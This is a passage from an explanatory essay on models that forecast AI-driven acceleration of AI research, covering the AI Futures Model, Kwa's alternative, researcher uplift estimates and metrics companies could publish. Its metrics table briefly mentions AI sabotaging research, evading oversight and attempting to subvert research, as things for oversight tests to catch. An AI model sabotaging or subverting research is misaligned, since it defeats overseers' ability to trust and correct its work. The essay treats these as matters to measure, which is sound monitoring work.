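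Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough at a given moment. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead simulates the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. It has three stages:

1. AI automates coding, ending with an "Automated Coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff.
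2. AI's research judgment improves until it matches that of the best human researcher.
3. AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Faster coding matters less and less as the company runs short of experimental compute. In the fastest simulations, progress then comes mainly from better research judgment, which gets more out of each experiment. This can sustain an acceleration only if research judgment improves faster than ideas get harder to find. That requirement is similar to the three-term condition, but it gives research judgment a separate role, which the economists have left for future work.

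The greater detail requires many more inputs. The model has 33 parameters, and according to the project, only some have a basis in data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". The original version forecast the date of the Automated Coder by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon, although nobody knew how long a time horizon the Automated Coder would need. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, found that one parameter, which describes whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

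In its 2026 update, the project gives the most weight to researchers' reports instead. A simplified version uses only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, estimates that AI now makes engineers at the leading companies twice as fast at coding, that the gain above 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20x speedup. At that rate, the gain would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19.

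Kokotajlo's 2x estimate draws on evidence including METR's trials, Anthropic's 4x poll and a colleague's private estimate. The same calculation would give 44 months if the true figure were 1.04x, which he considers roughly a lower bound, and 13 months if it were 4x. Disagreement about how much AI helps today could therefore move the forecast by about two and a half years.

The project also forecasts the Automated Coder from revenue and from the time horizon. All three methods give similar dates, which the authors find "somewhat encouraging". The agreement would be more convincing if the methods were independent, but the same people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that their existing views may still have biased them subconsciously. They also adjust the results afterwards. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's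 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters, which he describes as "basically educated guesses". His median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. He deliberately leaves out full automation and separate improvements in research judgment, so his model can't produce self-sustaining acceleration. It still predicts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, mostly because he assumes companies keep adding people and chips while AI takes over more tasks. Research could therefore speed up greatly without meeting the three-term condition.

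Kwa's results depend mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI leads to more automation. The weight on labour hardly affects his forecast dates, because labour and compute both grow fast. The weight matters much more in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which holds the supply of people and chips fixed.

People already use such growth models in policy arguments, despite the uncertain inputs. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to assess Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using new AI models for research. In its simulations, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, and this reasoning is more trustworthy than the exact number of days.

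### Data the companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the information that would most improve their estimate:

- **How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies.** Outsiders have little reliable information about the training compute of models released since 2024.
- **How research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI.** These shares are needed to measure the growth of research effort, and the last one would make the second estimate of *e* usable.
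- **How much AI contributes to research.** Besides AI's share of technical advances, they would like to know how well AI systems working alone do on real training problems.

They would also like randomised trials of how much extra capability adds to productivity. METR's November pilot, which came close to this design, found that people with Claude Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. That would be a gain of about 7% per ECI point if the two models were eight points apart, or about 15% if they were four points apart. A trial would need to cover a representative range of research work for its result to be comparable with the threshold.

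Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking AI research automation. Many of them concern human oversight, but several would also supply numbers for the growth model:

| Type | Metrics | Use in the growth model |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly reductions in the compute needed for a given performance | The compute reductions measure algorithmic progress, and the comparisons bear on the response of effort to capability |
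| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff views give a rough estimate of uplift |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Time records help to convert coding uplift into researcher uplift |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company uses its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | The first three help to measure the growth of research effort |

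Some of these figures would be easy to collect. Companies already know how much they spend on compute and staff, so they could calculate compute's share of research spending. That share is hard to interpret alone because it rises both when AI replaces people and when a company decides to train a larger model. A breakdown of compute use would help separate the two causes but would also reveal a lot to competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

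Even with better data, a forecaster could miss a sudden change. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do almost all of a company's research while one remaining human task, such as setting the overall direction, held back progress. Automating that task might barely change the metrics but speed up progress dramatically. An estimate of *e* made shortly beforehand would be far too low.
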